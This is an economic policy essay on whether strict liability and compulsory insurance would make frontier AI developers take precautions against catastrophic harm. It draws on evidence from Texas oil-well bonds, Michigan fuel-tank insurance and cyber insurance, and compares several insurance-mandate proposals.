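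A mistaken release also becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a lethal system is safe to release. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 41%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Trout stresses that it applies even if every developer means well.

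In a race, a developer may also think that its restraint would achieve little. If ten developers each add one percentage point to the chance of extinction, one that quits lowers its own staff's risk of death from 10% to 9% and gives up everything it hoped to gain. All ten might prefer that nobody took the risk, yet none stops. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who says he held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided that they were coming regardless, so "you can either be a spectator or a participant". If damages could be awarded after an extinction, each developer would at least have to count the deaths of strangers. The wish to survive doesn't give it a reason to do that, and in a race may not even lead it to protect its own people.

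### Could today's developers pay?

In 2025, Trout thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft would fail to pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, his ceiling for private insurance cover, because each had net assets and revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The start-ups looked less able to pay. Anthropic had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and a valuation of about $60 billion, and Trout thought a $20 billion bill could bankrupt it and smaller companies like Mistral and Cohere. Anthropic might avoid bankruptcy by raising more money. OpenAI had reached a valuation of $300 billion but had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024, and it too would have depended on its investors. Trout considered Musk's company xAI safer, partly because Musk had a fortune of about $374 billion. His fortune is a weak reason for confidence, since shareholders aren't normally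 liable for their company's debts. Musk could choose to rescue xAI, and courts occasionally make owners pay, but victims couldn't rely on either.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two leading start-ups, have since grown enormously. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking new investment at more than four times its 2025 valuation. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, so its figure is uncertain. A source told Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, over thirty times the figure Trout used. Revenue isn't profit, and both companies spend huge sums on computing, but investors would now have far more reason to pay a $20 billion bill to keep either company alive. Trout's doubts about the solvency of start-ups now apply mainly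 to the smaller ones.

But market value is a poor measure of what victims could collect. It depends on what investors expect a company to earn, and a disaster would change those expectations. The company could sell new shares to pay damages, but it could raise no more than its remaining value. The table shows how much of its value would have to survive to cover the damages, ignoring its other debts.

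| Damages owed | Company worth $300 billion, like OpenAI in March 2025 | Company worth $1.4 trillion, as OpenAI sought in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 7% | 1.4% |
| $125 billion, the cost of Hurricane Katrina | 42% | 9% |
| $500 billion | Cannot pay | 36% |
| $16 trillion, an estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States | Cannot pay | Cannot pay |

A company worth $1.4 trillion could therefore lose 95% of its value and still pay $20 billion. It could pay $500 billion only if it kept more than a third of its value just after its model had broken into the banks and hospitals. That might happen if investors blamed a single correctable error, but probably not if governments responded by banning models of that kind.

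If investors refused to help, the victims would have to rely on whatever a bankruptcy court could sell. Trout points out that start-ups' main assets are algorithms, brands and skilled staff. Staff can leave, and California law makes it hard to stop them from joining a competitor. Few buyers would want the brand, and the model that caused the disaster might be impossible to sell. Any computer chips the company owned rather than rented would keep some value, but even xAI's 200,000 advanced chips were worth only about $4 billion in 2025. Lenders with a claim on particular assets would generally be paid from them before the victims were. A company with a market value of $1.4 trillion might therefore have little more to offer its victims than the developer with $50 billion.

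Large technology companies can pay more because they have profitable businesses besides AI, and own buildings and data centres. They could probably survive a $125 billion judgment. A $500 billion judgment might exceed what some of them could pay, and $16 trillion is more than any of them could pay. Big companies can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests that courts could make parent companies liable, which would help most where the parent can control what its subsidiary does.

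### Is inability to pay the main problem?

Weil and Trout's earlier papers presented judgment-proofness as the main distortion in developers' incentives. Trout changed his mind in 2025, to his own surprise, and now considers other distortions, particularly competition and overconfidence, at least as important. He thinks Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This claim appeals to intuition, but a better argument supports it.

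Shavell's basic model counts only a firm's current assets. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose work Trout discusses, add the future profits that owners lose if the firm fails. Market value is a reasonable measure of those profits, so it matters more for deterrence than for compensation. Suppose a disaster would wipe out a company worth $1.4 trillion. Halving a 1% chance of that disaster is worth $7 billion to the owners, so they should be willing to spend $1 billion on precautions that achieve this, even if the victims would collect almost nothing. Owners who expected a government rescue would have less to lose, but they would still have reason to prevent a disaster.

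The same high valuation makes losing the race expensive. Suppose the precautions would also delay a new model, and the delay would add one percentage point to the chance of losing the whole business to a competitor. The delay would cost the owners $14 billion in expectation, twice what the precautions save them. Even if the company had another $500 billion, enough to pay its victims in full, the precautions would save it only $9.5 billion, and it would still refuse to take them. Society would lose much less than $14 billion from the delay, because most of what the company loses would go to its competitor.

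Overconfidence can have a similar effect even without a race. If the managers think the danger is a tenth of its true size, they will value the precautions at $0.7 billion and decline to spend $1 billion on them. An insurer that knew the true odds could correct their estimate, but the discount it could offer for taking the precautions would be only $0.1 billion on $20 billion of cover.

These examples show how competition and overconfidence could outweigh inability to pay, but they don't establish that they do. Trout supports the claim about competition with reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband a team working on the control of future superhuman systems. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research prioritized more. This evidence suggests that developers have neglected catastrophic risks, but it doesn't isolate the cause,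 because judgment-proof firms would neglect those risks too. Trout himself finds the evidence from other industries stronger for judgment-proofness, and studies disagree about whether competition increases pollution. His case for the new ranking therefore rests largely on theory and on the large sums that developers can now raise.

The two sides are also partly talking about different sizes of disaster. Trout is right that the leading developers could probably pay for a $20 billion disaster, and their growth since 2025 has strengthened his case. But he chose that amount because insurers could cover it, and being able to pay it doesn't mean developers could pay for the disasters that worry people most. It is doubtful that they could pay $500 billion, and they could not pay $16 trillion, so Weil's diagnosis still applies to societal-scale harm.

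The ranking affects which of an insurer's tools matter. A risk-priced premium can make a small start-up take account of harm it couldn't otherwise pay for, but it does much less to curb a race between companies. Trout concedes that if insurers only charged accurate premiums, each company would face the same trade-off between safety and speed as before. He expects insurers to help mainly by requiring minimum precautions and paying for safety research. Requirements would work best if every serious competitor had to meet them, since a company that could buy cover with looser requirements, or go without, would have an advantage over the rest.

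## Whether compulsory insurance has made risky firms safer

Most American states require taxi firms to carry liability insurance or post a bond, and owners of landfills and underground fuel tanks face similar rules. These rules help victims collect compensation. Economists have also studied whether the rules prevent accidents, and the best evidence concerns oil drillers and petrol stations.

The case for compulsory insurance rests on four assumptions. The first is that a firm won't choose to insure liability it can escape through bankruptcy, so the law has to make it. The other three are that the insurer can tell how careful the firm is, that it changes the premium or refuses cover accordingly, and that the firm finds it cheaper to improve than to pay more or shut down. If the insurer can't tell how careful firms are, a high premium may still drive some dangerous ones out of business, but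 those that remain have no reason to take more care.

### Making firms hold the money themselves

A law could instead require firms to own enough to pay for the harm they might do, without involving insurers. Take the start-up from the previous section, which has $2 billion and might do $15 billion of damage. Suppose the chance of that is 1% a year, and precautions costing $50 million a year would halve it. The precautions would prevent $75 million of expected harm a year, which is more than they cost, but they would save the start-up only $10 million a year because it can't lose more than its $2 billion. The table shows what a firm would do under each rule if it cared only about its average profit.

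| Rule | Does the firm take the precautions? | It does the work if that is worth more each year than |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | No | $20 million |
| Must own $15 billion | Yes | $125 million |
| Must hold $15 billion of cover, and the insurer can check the precautions | Yes | $125 million |
| Must hold $15 billion of cover, and the insurer can't check | No | $150 million |

The best outcome for society costs $125 million, including both the precautions and the expected harm that remains. The asset requirement achieves this without an inspector, because a firm with $15 billion to lose has its own reason to be careful. But the start-up has only $2 billion, so it can't do the work, however valuable, unless investors put up another $13 billion. Compulsory insurance lets the start-up operate, but leads it to take the precautions only if the insurer can check them. Shavell's 2005 comparison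 of the two policies centered on the same trade-off.

The choice between asset requirements and compulsory insurance may also depend on what the firm controls. Drawing on Shavell, Trout reads the theory as favouring asset requirements where a firm mainly affects how likely an accident is. He thinks insurance might be better where the firm mainly affects how bad the accident is, citing 2019 work by Chulyoung Kim and Paul Koh.

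Neither compulsory insurance nor an asset requirement does much about a $500 billion loss. A $20 billion asset requirement would not affect the developer that already has $50 billion, and a $500 billion requirement would shut down nearly every developer. Compulsory cover of $20 billion would at least give an insurer a financial stake in the developer's safety. For the largest developers, then, the case for requiring insurance rather than assets depends on what the insurer does to make them safer.

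### Bonds for Texas oil wells

The early evidence concerns the problem that compulsory insurance is meant to solve. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued that small firms, which have few assets for victims to claim, multiplied in dangerous American industries during the 1970s, just as the law began to hold companies liable more aggressively for slow-acting hazards such as workplace carcinogens. They didn't test whether insurance helps. In *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), Boomhower objects that studies like theirs compare industries or firms that may differ in other ways, such as experience or skill.

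Boomhower had a better experiment, Texas's bond requirement for oil and gas producers. Wells left unplugged after production ends can pollute groundwater, and plugging one costs thousands of dollars. A small producer could avoid that cost by going out of business and leaving its "orphan" wells to the state. In 2001 Texas extended the bond requirement from some producers to all of them. A firm could deposit its own assets with the regulator or pay an insurer for a surety bond, a promise to cover environmental costs the firm leaves behind, up to a fixed amount.

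With a surety bond, unlike ordinary liability insurance, the insurer pays only what the firm can't, so the firm still stands to lose everything it owns. The insurer can also demand collateral, sometimes from outside the business. Bonds therefore create less moral hazard than ordinary insurance would. According to the American Economic Association, insurers base the price on a driller's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record.

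Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first applied, often many years earlier, so it was close to random. A firm that renewed in February could operate without a bond for nearly a year longer than a similar firm that renewed in March. Boomhower found that the rule pushed about 6% of producers out of the market immediately, an increase of almost 70% on the normal exit rate. The firms that left were mostly small and more likely to have poor environmental records.

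The rule affected small firms much more than large ones. Among the smallest fifth of established producers, 28% left in the first year of the rule, up from 17% the year before, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among the largest fifth, 7% left in each year. Of the firms that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut production by 4% to 5%, while production in the largest fifth didn't change. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, reports that most of the smaller firms' output passed to larger firms with better records.

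Pollution seems to have fallen too. Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about three afterwards. The rate at which firms broke environmental rules fell by about 23%. These figures are less reliable than those for exit because they come from a before-and-after comparison that doesn't use the staggered renewal dates. But the fall in orphan wells was abrupt and came almost entirely from small firms, as the judgment-proof theory predicts.

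All this happened even though the bonds were too small. *Managing Environmental Liability*, an analysis of 13 states' spending on orphan wells, found that in 11 of the states the required bonds wouldn't cover the average cost of plugging a well. In Texas, bonds covered only a sixth of clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). So partial cover can change behaviour, which is encouraging for AI, where no one could buy full cover. But a fifth of Texas producers had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so even a modest bond was a serious expense for them.

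### Fuel tanks in Michigan

In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay at least $1 million for a leak. Private cover was expensive and hard to find, so many states set up funds to pay for leaks instead. Owners typically paid the fund $100 per tank each year, whether the tank was new fibreglass or rusting steel, and drivers paid for most of the fund through a fuel tax.

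By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going. Michigan closed its fund to new claims and, from July 1995, required tank owners to buy private insurance. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used records of about 236,000 tanks to compare what happened next in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana.

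Private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One asked $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old, and added 10% to 20% after a leak. An owner replacing a tank could spend up to $3,000 extra on a double-walled model and save more than $5,300 in premiums over its life. Insurers refused to cover some systems because they were too dangerous. In 1997, one turned down a bare steel system from 1975.

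| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal technical standards were tightening. But they fell more in Michigan than in Illinois, by 1.53 per 100 sites, a difference of about 3,200 leaks over eight years and roughly $400 million in clean-up costs. Half of that difference came from stations that stayed open throughout and half from stations that closed. Michigan didn't lose a larger share of its stations than Illinois, but the ones it lost had leaked more.

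Yin and colleagues think it unlikely that Michigan's owners started hiding leaks to keep their premiums down, because concealment carried a fine of $11,000 a day and buyers routinely test the soil before purchasing a site. They also have evidence that doesn't depend on owners reporting leaks honestly. At stations that operated throughout the period, the number of tanks over 20 years old held steady in Michigan while it rose by 31% in Illinois.

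The result still comes from a single state, which started with the worst record and so had the most room to improve. The published margins of error account for mistakes in recording leaks, but not for other changes peculiar to Michigan after 1995. Yin and colleagues wanted to see the finding replicated in the nine states that later closed their funds. A companion study, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), provides some support. As Boomhower describes it, leaks decreased in seven states after owners had to buy private insurance, though he notes that the state-level data can't show how individual firms responded.

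More importantly, every owner in the Michigan study had cover both before and after the change. The study compares insurers that charged riskier owners more with a public fund that didn't, so it can't show whether compulsory insurance makes firms safer than ordinary liability without insurance. The public fund probably made owners more careless than they would have been if they had to pay the bills themselves. Some of the improvement under the insurers may have come from ending that subsidy.

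The Texas study comes closer to comparing cover with no cover, because many Texas producers previously had no bond. Together, the two studies are good evidence that compulsory cover can reduce harm by small firms when insurers know which firms are dangerous.

### Why insurers often prevent little

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, makes the general case against expecting insurance to make firms safer elsewhere. Trout summarises the sceptics as saying that insurers often fail to control moral hazard or cooperate with each other, and charge too little to win market share. The debate is over how often insurance reduces harm. Nobody denies that it sometimes does, and Trout even cites Abraham and Schwarcz in support of compulsory cover for firms that can't pay for the harm they cause.

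Competition gives insurers a reason to neglect prevention. Suppose an industry's businesses cause $100 million of insured losses a year, and $2 million of research would show them how to avoid 5% of those losses. The research is worth $5 million a year to the industry's insurers together. An insurer with a tenth of the market saves only $500,000 in the first year, and when its policies come up for renewal, its rivals can match its lower prices without having paid for the research. The insurer can make more money by spending the $2 million on finding clients.

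Cyber insurance is the most relevant test, because insurers have sold it for more than two decades to companies whose technology keeps changing. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurance has largely failed to make those companies more secure.

Cyber insurers had poor data from the start. American law required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, which companies preferred to keep quiet. Insurers gradually collected claims data of their own, but attackers changed their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many clients' premiums.

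Insurers also had trouble telling careful clients from careless ones. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company can truthfully report that it uses encryption or two-step login and still have set it up badly. An insurer that wanted a closer look risked losing the client to a rival that asked fewer questions. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid no less for insurance.

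Insurers had little evidence about which safeguards worked, so it wasn't clear which ones they should have asked for. Evidence was scarce partly because of the lawyers whom insurers often supplied to oversee investigations after an attack. A lawyer might not want anyone to write down which safeguards had been missing, since a plaintiff could use the document in court. This protected the client and the insurer from a lawsuit, but left both less able to prevent the next attack.

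Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for many AI risks, though not for self-driving cars, whose crashes are frequent and hard to hide. They don't claim that regulators know which safeguards to require either. They prefer compulsory reporting, which would give insurers and governments data to learn from. They think Congress could have required it for cyberattacks twenty years earlier if it hadn't counted on insurers to collect the data.

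### Trout's replies

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts much of this history but thinks cyber insurers have since improved. Many now scan their clients' systems continuously and get information from the cloud companies that host them. They have also converged on some standard requirements, including two-step login and software that detects intruders on individual machines. Trout infers that an AI insurer could do something similar from the start, by refusing to insure a developer until it met a demanding safety standard and by continually attacking the developer's systems to find weaknesses.

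This is his best reply, because an insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover without pricing the risk accurately. It doesn't have to know whether the safeguard cuts the risk by 10% or 60%, but it does need some reason to think the safeguard works. Two-step login had a long track record, and no safeguard against an escaped model has one.

Trout's evidence from cyber insurance is also weaker than it looks. He points out that insurers run cyber profitably by keeping claims well below premiums. But an insurer can do that by tripling its premiums, as some did after the ransomware wave, without preventing any attacks. Settling the question would require comparing attacks on insured companies with attacks on similar uninsured companies.

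He has a second answer for the case where insurers can't distinguish safe developers from dangerous ones. Even a premium based on crude measures, such as a company's size or how widely it deploys its models, rises as the company does more, so it discourages excessive activity, though not carelessness. In the last row of the start-up table, the firm takes no precautions but gives up any work worth less than $150 million a year, whereas before it would have gone ahead for anything above $20 million.

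This works well when the policy covers the whole loss, but much less well when the loss is $500 billion. A $20 billion policy would cost the developer with $50 billion in assets about $0.2 billion a year, before the insurer's expenses and profit. That is 4% of the developer's $5 billion of expected annual harm and 0.4% of its assets, so the premium wouldn't slow the race by much.

Trout's answer to the problem of lawyers is again strict liability, combined with rules that force companies to disclose incidents. His example is workers' compensation. American laws of the 1910s made employers clearly responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

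Those two decades also brought new machinery, the Depression and a world war, so it's hard to say how much of the fall insurers caused. Comparisons between states offer some support for strict liability itself. Boomhower cites a 2002 study in which Anna Alberini and David Austin found fewer toxic releases in states with strict liability, except among the smallest firms. The exception suggests that strict liability does little to deter firms that can't pay, which is an argument for adding compulsory insurance.

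Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health or other insurance. Strict liability would make companies liable for far more injuries, adding a second layer of insurance on the same losses, which the public would pay for through higher prices. This objection is strongest for common injuries. Strict liability that applied only to catastrophes would duplicate much less cover, since victims' own insurers couldn't pay for most of a $500 billion loss either.

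Strict liability would not end the arguments in court either. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious software, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, and a developer and its insurer would still gain by making its involvement harder to prove. Disclosure rules help here, and Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff on them. All three welcomed California's 2025 law requiring large developers to report their risks and safeguards. But the law limits the penalty to $1 million for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so the penalty adds almost nothing to what a developer has to lose.

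### From petrol stations to frontier developers

Deterrence depends on a firm's size compared with the harm it could do. Frontier developers are much larger than Texas oil producers, but a developer with $50 billion that could cause a $500 billion disaster is in the same position as a small driller with leaking wells.

But a mandate would affect a leading AI developer differently from a small driller. The Texas rule worked by burdening firms that struggled to afford a bond. The largest fifth of producers could afford one easily, and neither left nor cut production. A leading developer required to hold $20 billion of cover would be in their position. A mandate would therefore most likely affect which newcomers can stay in the business. It might keep out a reckless start-up with no assets, which would be valuable if such a company got close to the frontier, but it would also protect the incumbents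 from safer competitors that couldn't find an insurer.

Michigan gives more reason to hope that insurance can change what the big companies do. The premiums there were small compared with the cost of running a petrol station, and they didn't force compliant stations to close. Owners still replaced old tanks, because replacement had become slightly cheaper than waiting. A developer might respond similarly to a discount of $0.1 billion a year on its $20 billion of cover. It would adopt safeguards that cost less than that, such as tighter control over who can copy a model, if the insurer could show that they cut the risk enough to earn the discount, but it wouldn't delay a product worth billions.

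The tank insurers knew which tanks were likely to leak, though. Engineers understood corrosion, and thousands of leaks a year confirmed that old, single-walled steel tanks were dangerous. Each leak cost about $125,000 to clean up, so insurers could afford to make mistakes and learn from them. An insurer covering five or six AI developers against a disaster that has never happened has no comparable record, so it couldn't tell from claims whether its discounts rewarded the right precautions. An economist trying to repeat the Michigan study on AI would have the same problem.

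Having so few clients would let an AI insurer monitor each one closely. A premium of $0.2 billion could pay for a permanent team inside each developer. A tank insurer that earned $1,500 a year from a station couldn't keep an engineer on site, and a cyber insurer with thousands of small clients has to rely on forms and automated scans. Nuclear insurers, who also have few clients and little accident data, rely heavily on inspections. A team inside an AI developer would still have to work out which dangers to look for, but it would learn far more about the developer than it could from a questionnaire.

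An insurer would also need to be able to refuse cover. Texas let hundreds of small producers go out of business when they couldn't or wouldn't get a bond, and probably few people outside the industry noticed. If the law made cover compulsory for frontier developers, an insurer that refused one of them would be closing a company that may be worth over a trillion dollars, and the government would come under great pressure to find the company another insurer or waive the rule. The state tank funds faced similar but much milder pressure. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency told Yin and colleagues that some funds could refuse to pay owners who had broken the technical rules but didn't always do so, because both the owners and the state legislators had come to think of payment as an entitlement.

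## Proposals to make frontier AI developers insure against catastrophe

A law that makes developers insure must specify who has to buy cover, which harms it includes, how much they must buy and who may sell it. Trout has sketched three such laws since 2024 and recommends two of them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes that insurers do the checking that several American proposals would give to private auditors. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, relies on liability alone.

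| Proposal | Who must insure | Against what | For how much | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* | Developers of frontier models | "Critical AI occurrences" | Not specified, though liability has a cap, perhaps $200 billion | Probably a pool of insurers or a mutual |
| Trout's shallow mandate, which he advises against | Many developers and the businesses that deploy their models | A wide range of harms, with exclusions allowed | About $100 million | Any insurer, including the developer's own captive |
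| Trout's deep mandate | A few developers at the frontier | Named catastrophes that the insurer can't exclude | $2 billion or more | A highly rated insurer, but not a pure captive |
| Weil's mandate | Frontier developers | Harms that private insurers can pay for | A minimum set by the government | Competing insurers |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Nobody | Developers are liable for catastrophic harm | No requirement | No requirement |

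### Strict liability up to a cap

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* defines critical AI occurrences as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout suggests that a statute could identify them by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the weapon involved or the infrastructure affected. Suppose a model breaks into the controls of a power grid, and engineers stop it after one substation burns. The event could count as a critical AI occurrence because it nearly caused a catastrophe, and the developer would then be liable for the damage to the substation without proof of carelessness. The developer could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it.

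Liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. One accident would then produce claims under one liability policy instead of dozens, and insurers could commit more money to that policy. Trout and colleagues explain that the developer can usually still recover money from its suppliers or business partners, so it may not bear the whole loss.

The $200 billion cap is harder to defend. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a legal cap does little damage if it is well above what the developer could afford and insurance is compulsory. In 2024, $200 billion was far beyond any AI start-up's means. But the analyst Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $132 billion. The company raised another $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according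 to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The total is about $213 billion, before subtracting debts and enormous commitments to computing suppliers.

Trout also thinks that developers who stood to lose much more than $200 billion would cut back their work rather than make it safer. But the higher liability would give them reason to take some precautions. Suppose a developer has a 1% annual chance of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year, but with liability capped at $200 billion it would save the developer only $1 billion, so even a developer that could pay the full damages wouldn't buy it.

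The cap also doesn't obviously make insurance cheaper. The policy limit already restricts what the insurer pays, however much the developer owes. The cap would lower the premium only if the developer had to insure all of its liability, and private insurers couldn't sell it $200 billion of cover.

### A hundred million dollars or two billion

In 2025 Trout examined how the mandate should be drafted, because he thinks a badly drafted one would achieve almost nothing. In the shallow version he describes, thousands of AI businesses would each need about $100 million of cover for a long list of harms. Several insurers would probably compete to sell it. They would do a little modelling, set a price and adjust it as claims came in. Some would charge too little in order to win clients and data, particularly if the law let financially weak insurers sell the cover.

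If the law let them, these insurers would exclude catastrophes such as the failure of critical infrastructure, the accidents that developers have the least incentive to prevent. If the law banned the exclusions, catastrophe would become one item in a broad policy with a small limit. An insider told Trout that an insurer might at best form a working group on catastrophic risk, and at worst would assign it to somebody already overworked. The mandate would at least push insurers to state clearly which policies cover AI.

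Trout's deep mandate would cover only the few frontier developers and only specific catastrophes. These would include failures of critical infrastructure, harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and perhaps widespread failures among AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial rating and have at least $2 billion at stake for each developer. Trout expects that waiting for claims would then be too expensive, so the insurer would invest in modelling and prevention from the start.

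But insurers may not want to sell such a policy. From conversations with them, Trout concludes that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. He expects the market to fail much above $500 million. That amount is a fortieth of his $20 billion ceiling for one company, which again suggests that insurers lack knowledge rather than money.

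These estimates are informed impressions. Trout works for an AI insurer that might gain from a mandate, though it didn't fund his paper. It isn't clear which way this interest would bias the estimates, because high prices make a mandate look expensive, while scarce cover makes government action look necessary.

### Captives, mutuals and a compulsory pool

A rich developer could most easily satisfy a mandate by insuring itself. OpenAI has already considered a form of self-insurance, drawing on about $60 billion from its investors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. If the law allowed it, a developer could set up a pure captive, an insurer that it owns and that covers only its own risks, but both the premium and any loss would stay within the same corporate group.

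Requiring a captive is therefore much like requiring the developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. It ensures that the developer can pay the first $2 billion, which is hardly in doubt for a company like Anthropic that holds 66 times as much in cash. It does nothing about the race or about overconfidence, because the captive answers to the managers whose judgement it is supposed to check. The parent can also have the captive take on more risk and ignore a lower financial rating, because a captive, unlike an ordinary insurer, has no other clients to lose. Trout adds that if the biggest developers all left for captives, the smaller ones would have trouble finding cover.

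Trout would rather have the developers form a mutual, an insurer that they own together, which he and his colleagues call a group captive. Its members would share one another's losses. Suppose five developers share every loss equally and one of them causes $2 billion of insured damage. It pays $400 million and its competitors pay the other $1.6 billion, so they have a reason to ask how it tests its models. A mutual also returns its surplus to its members, which lowers the cost, and it could borrow their engineers. Trout says that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals.

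The shared cost wouldn't worry companies this rich, though. If one member had a 1% annual chance of a full claim, each of its competitors would expect to lose $4 million a year as a result. Reputation is a stronger motive, since Trout and his co-authors expect an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident to hurt every frontier company. A mutual could act on that concern by inspecting its members. But its members also share an interest in moving fast, and each would have to let a body partly staffed by its competitors examine its unreleased models.

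If the developers couldn't agree on a mutual, Trout would have the government force insurers into a joint underwriting association. He expects this pool to charge more than a mutual and prevent somewhat less harm, and he would use the threat of it to push developers to cooperate. Nuclear insurance has precedents for both arrangements.

Either body would probably be a monopoly, which Trout mostly welcomes. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit of its safety research, and he cites work on Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopolies invest more in preventing losses. But under negligence, courts often judge a firm's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping everyone's standards low. It might even oppose a developer that wanted to raise them. Strict liability removes that incentive, which is another reason to combine it with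 this kind of mandate.

### What would $200 million a year change?

At ten per cent of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. Insurers mentioned that rate for much smaller policies, so the real premium could be higher. Trout says the leading developers could afford it, and they have grown so much since he wrote that the cost would now be almost trivial for them.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $200 million as a share of it |
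|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | 52% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4.4% |
| November 2026, as an annual rate | $81 billion | 0.25% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Anthropic's IPO*, and the latest comes from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). A run rate scales up recent sales to a full year and may not last. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports actual revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. On either measure, the premium is about one day's revenue. Anthropic still made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of the year, so an extra $100 million over six months would be noticeable, but it would be small compared with the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the same period.

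Trout hopes that a premium will make an overconfident developer more cautious by replacing a remote, uncertain cost with a definite annual one. That might have worked in 2024, but a premium equal to one day's revenue probably won't.

The reward for being careful would be smaller still. If the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, expected claims are $20 million, and the other $180 million of the premium pays for the insurer's uncertainty, capital and profit. Precautions that halve the chance reduce expected claims by $10 million. Even an insurer that halved the whole premium would save the developer only $100 million. The owners of a company worth $2 trillion, Anthropic's value on its first day of trading, already have an expected gain of $10 billion from halving a 1% chance of losing everything. Another $100 million won't make them careful if that gain doesn't.

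An insurer's refusal to provide cover could cost a developer much more. Grandhi reports that models less than six months old produced over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, which comes to about $4.5 billion a month. If a refusal delayed the next model by a month and cost the company a tenth of that amount, the loss would be about $450 million, more than two years of premiums.

But a high premium also gives the insurer a reason to cover a risky developer. Suppose a developer has a 5% annual chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The insurer collects a $200 million premium and expects to pay $100 million in claims, while the expected loss to society is $25 billion. Leaving aside the cost of holding capital, the insurer would expect to profit at this premium as long as the annual chance of disaster stayed below 10%.

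The insurer makes more money if it can reduce the danger after accepting the client. Halving the 5% chance saves it $50 million a year, enough to pay for a large team of engineers. A monopoly insurer can also demand precautions without losing the client to a rival. The policy's conditions therefore seem more likely than its price to change a leading developer's conduct, but the insurer must still be able to make a believable threat to refuse coverage.

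### Insurers or licensed verifiers?

Weil favours compulsory insurance over a competing plan, in which governments would license private organisations to check developers. Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom have developed versions of this plan. They argue that specialist verifiers would know the technology better than a government agency and could update their standards faster. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets officials approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court.

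In these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier. Weil compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. A verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The problem gets worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, because the developer then gains more from earning the certificate than from reducing the risk in other ways.

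According to Weil, supporters answer that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that passes too many developers. He replies that a government expert enough to catch bad technical judgements would have little need for private verifiers. That does not necessarily follow, because an agency might be able to recheck a few assessments thoroughly without having the staff to do them all.

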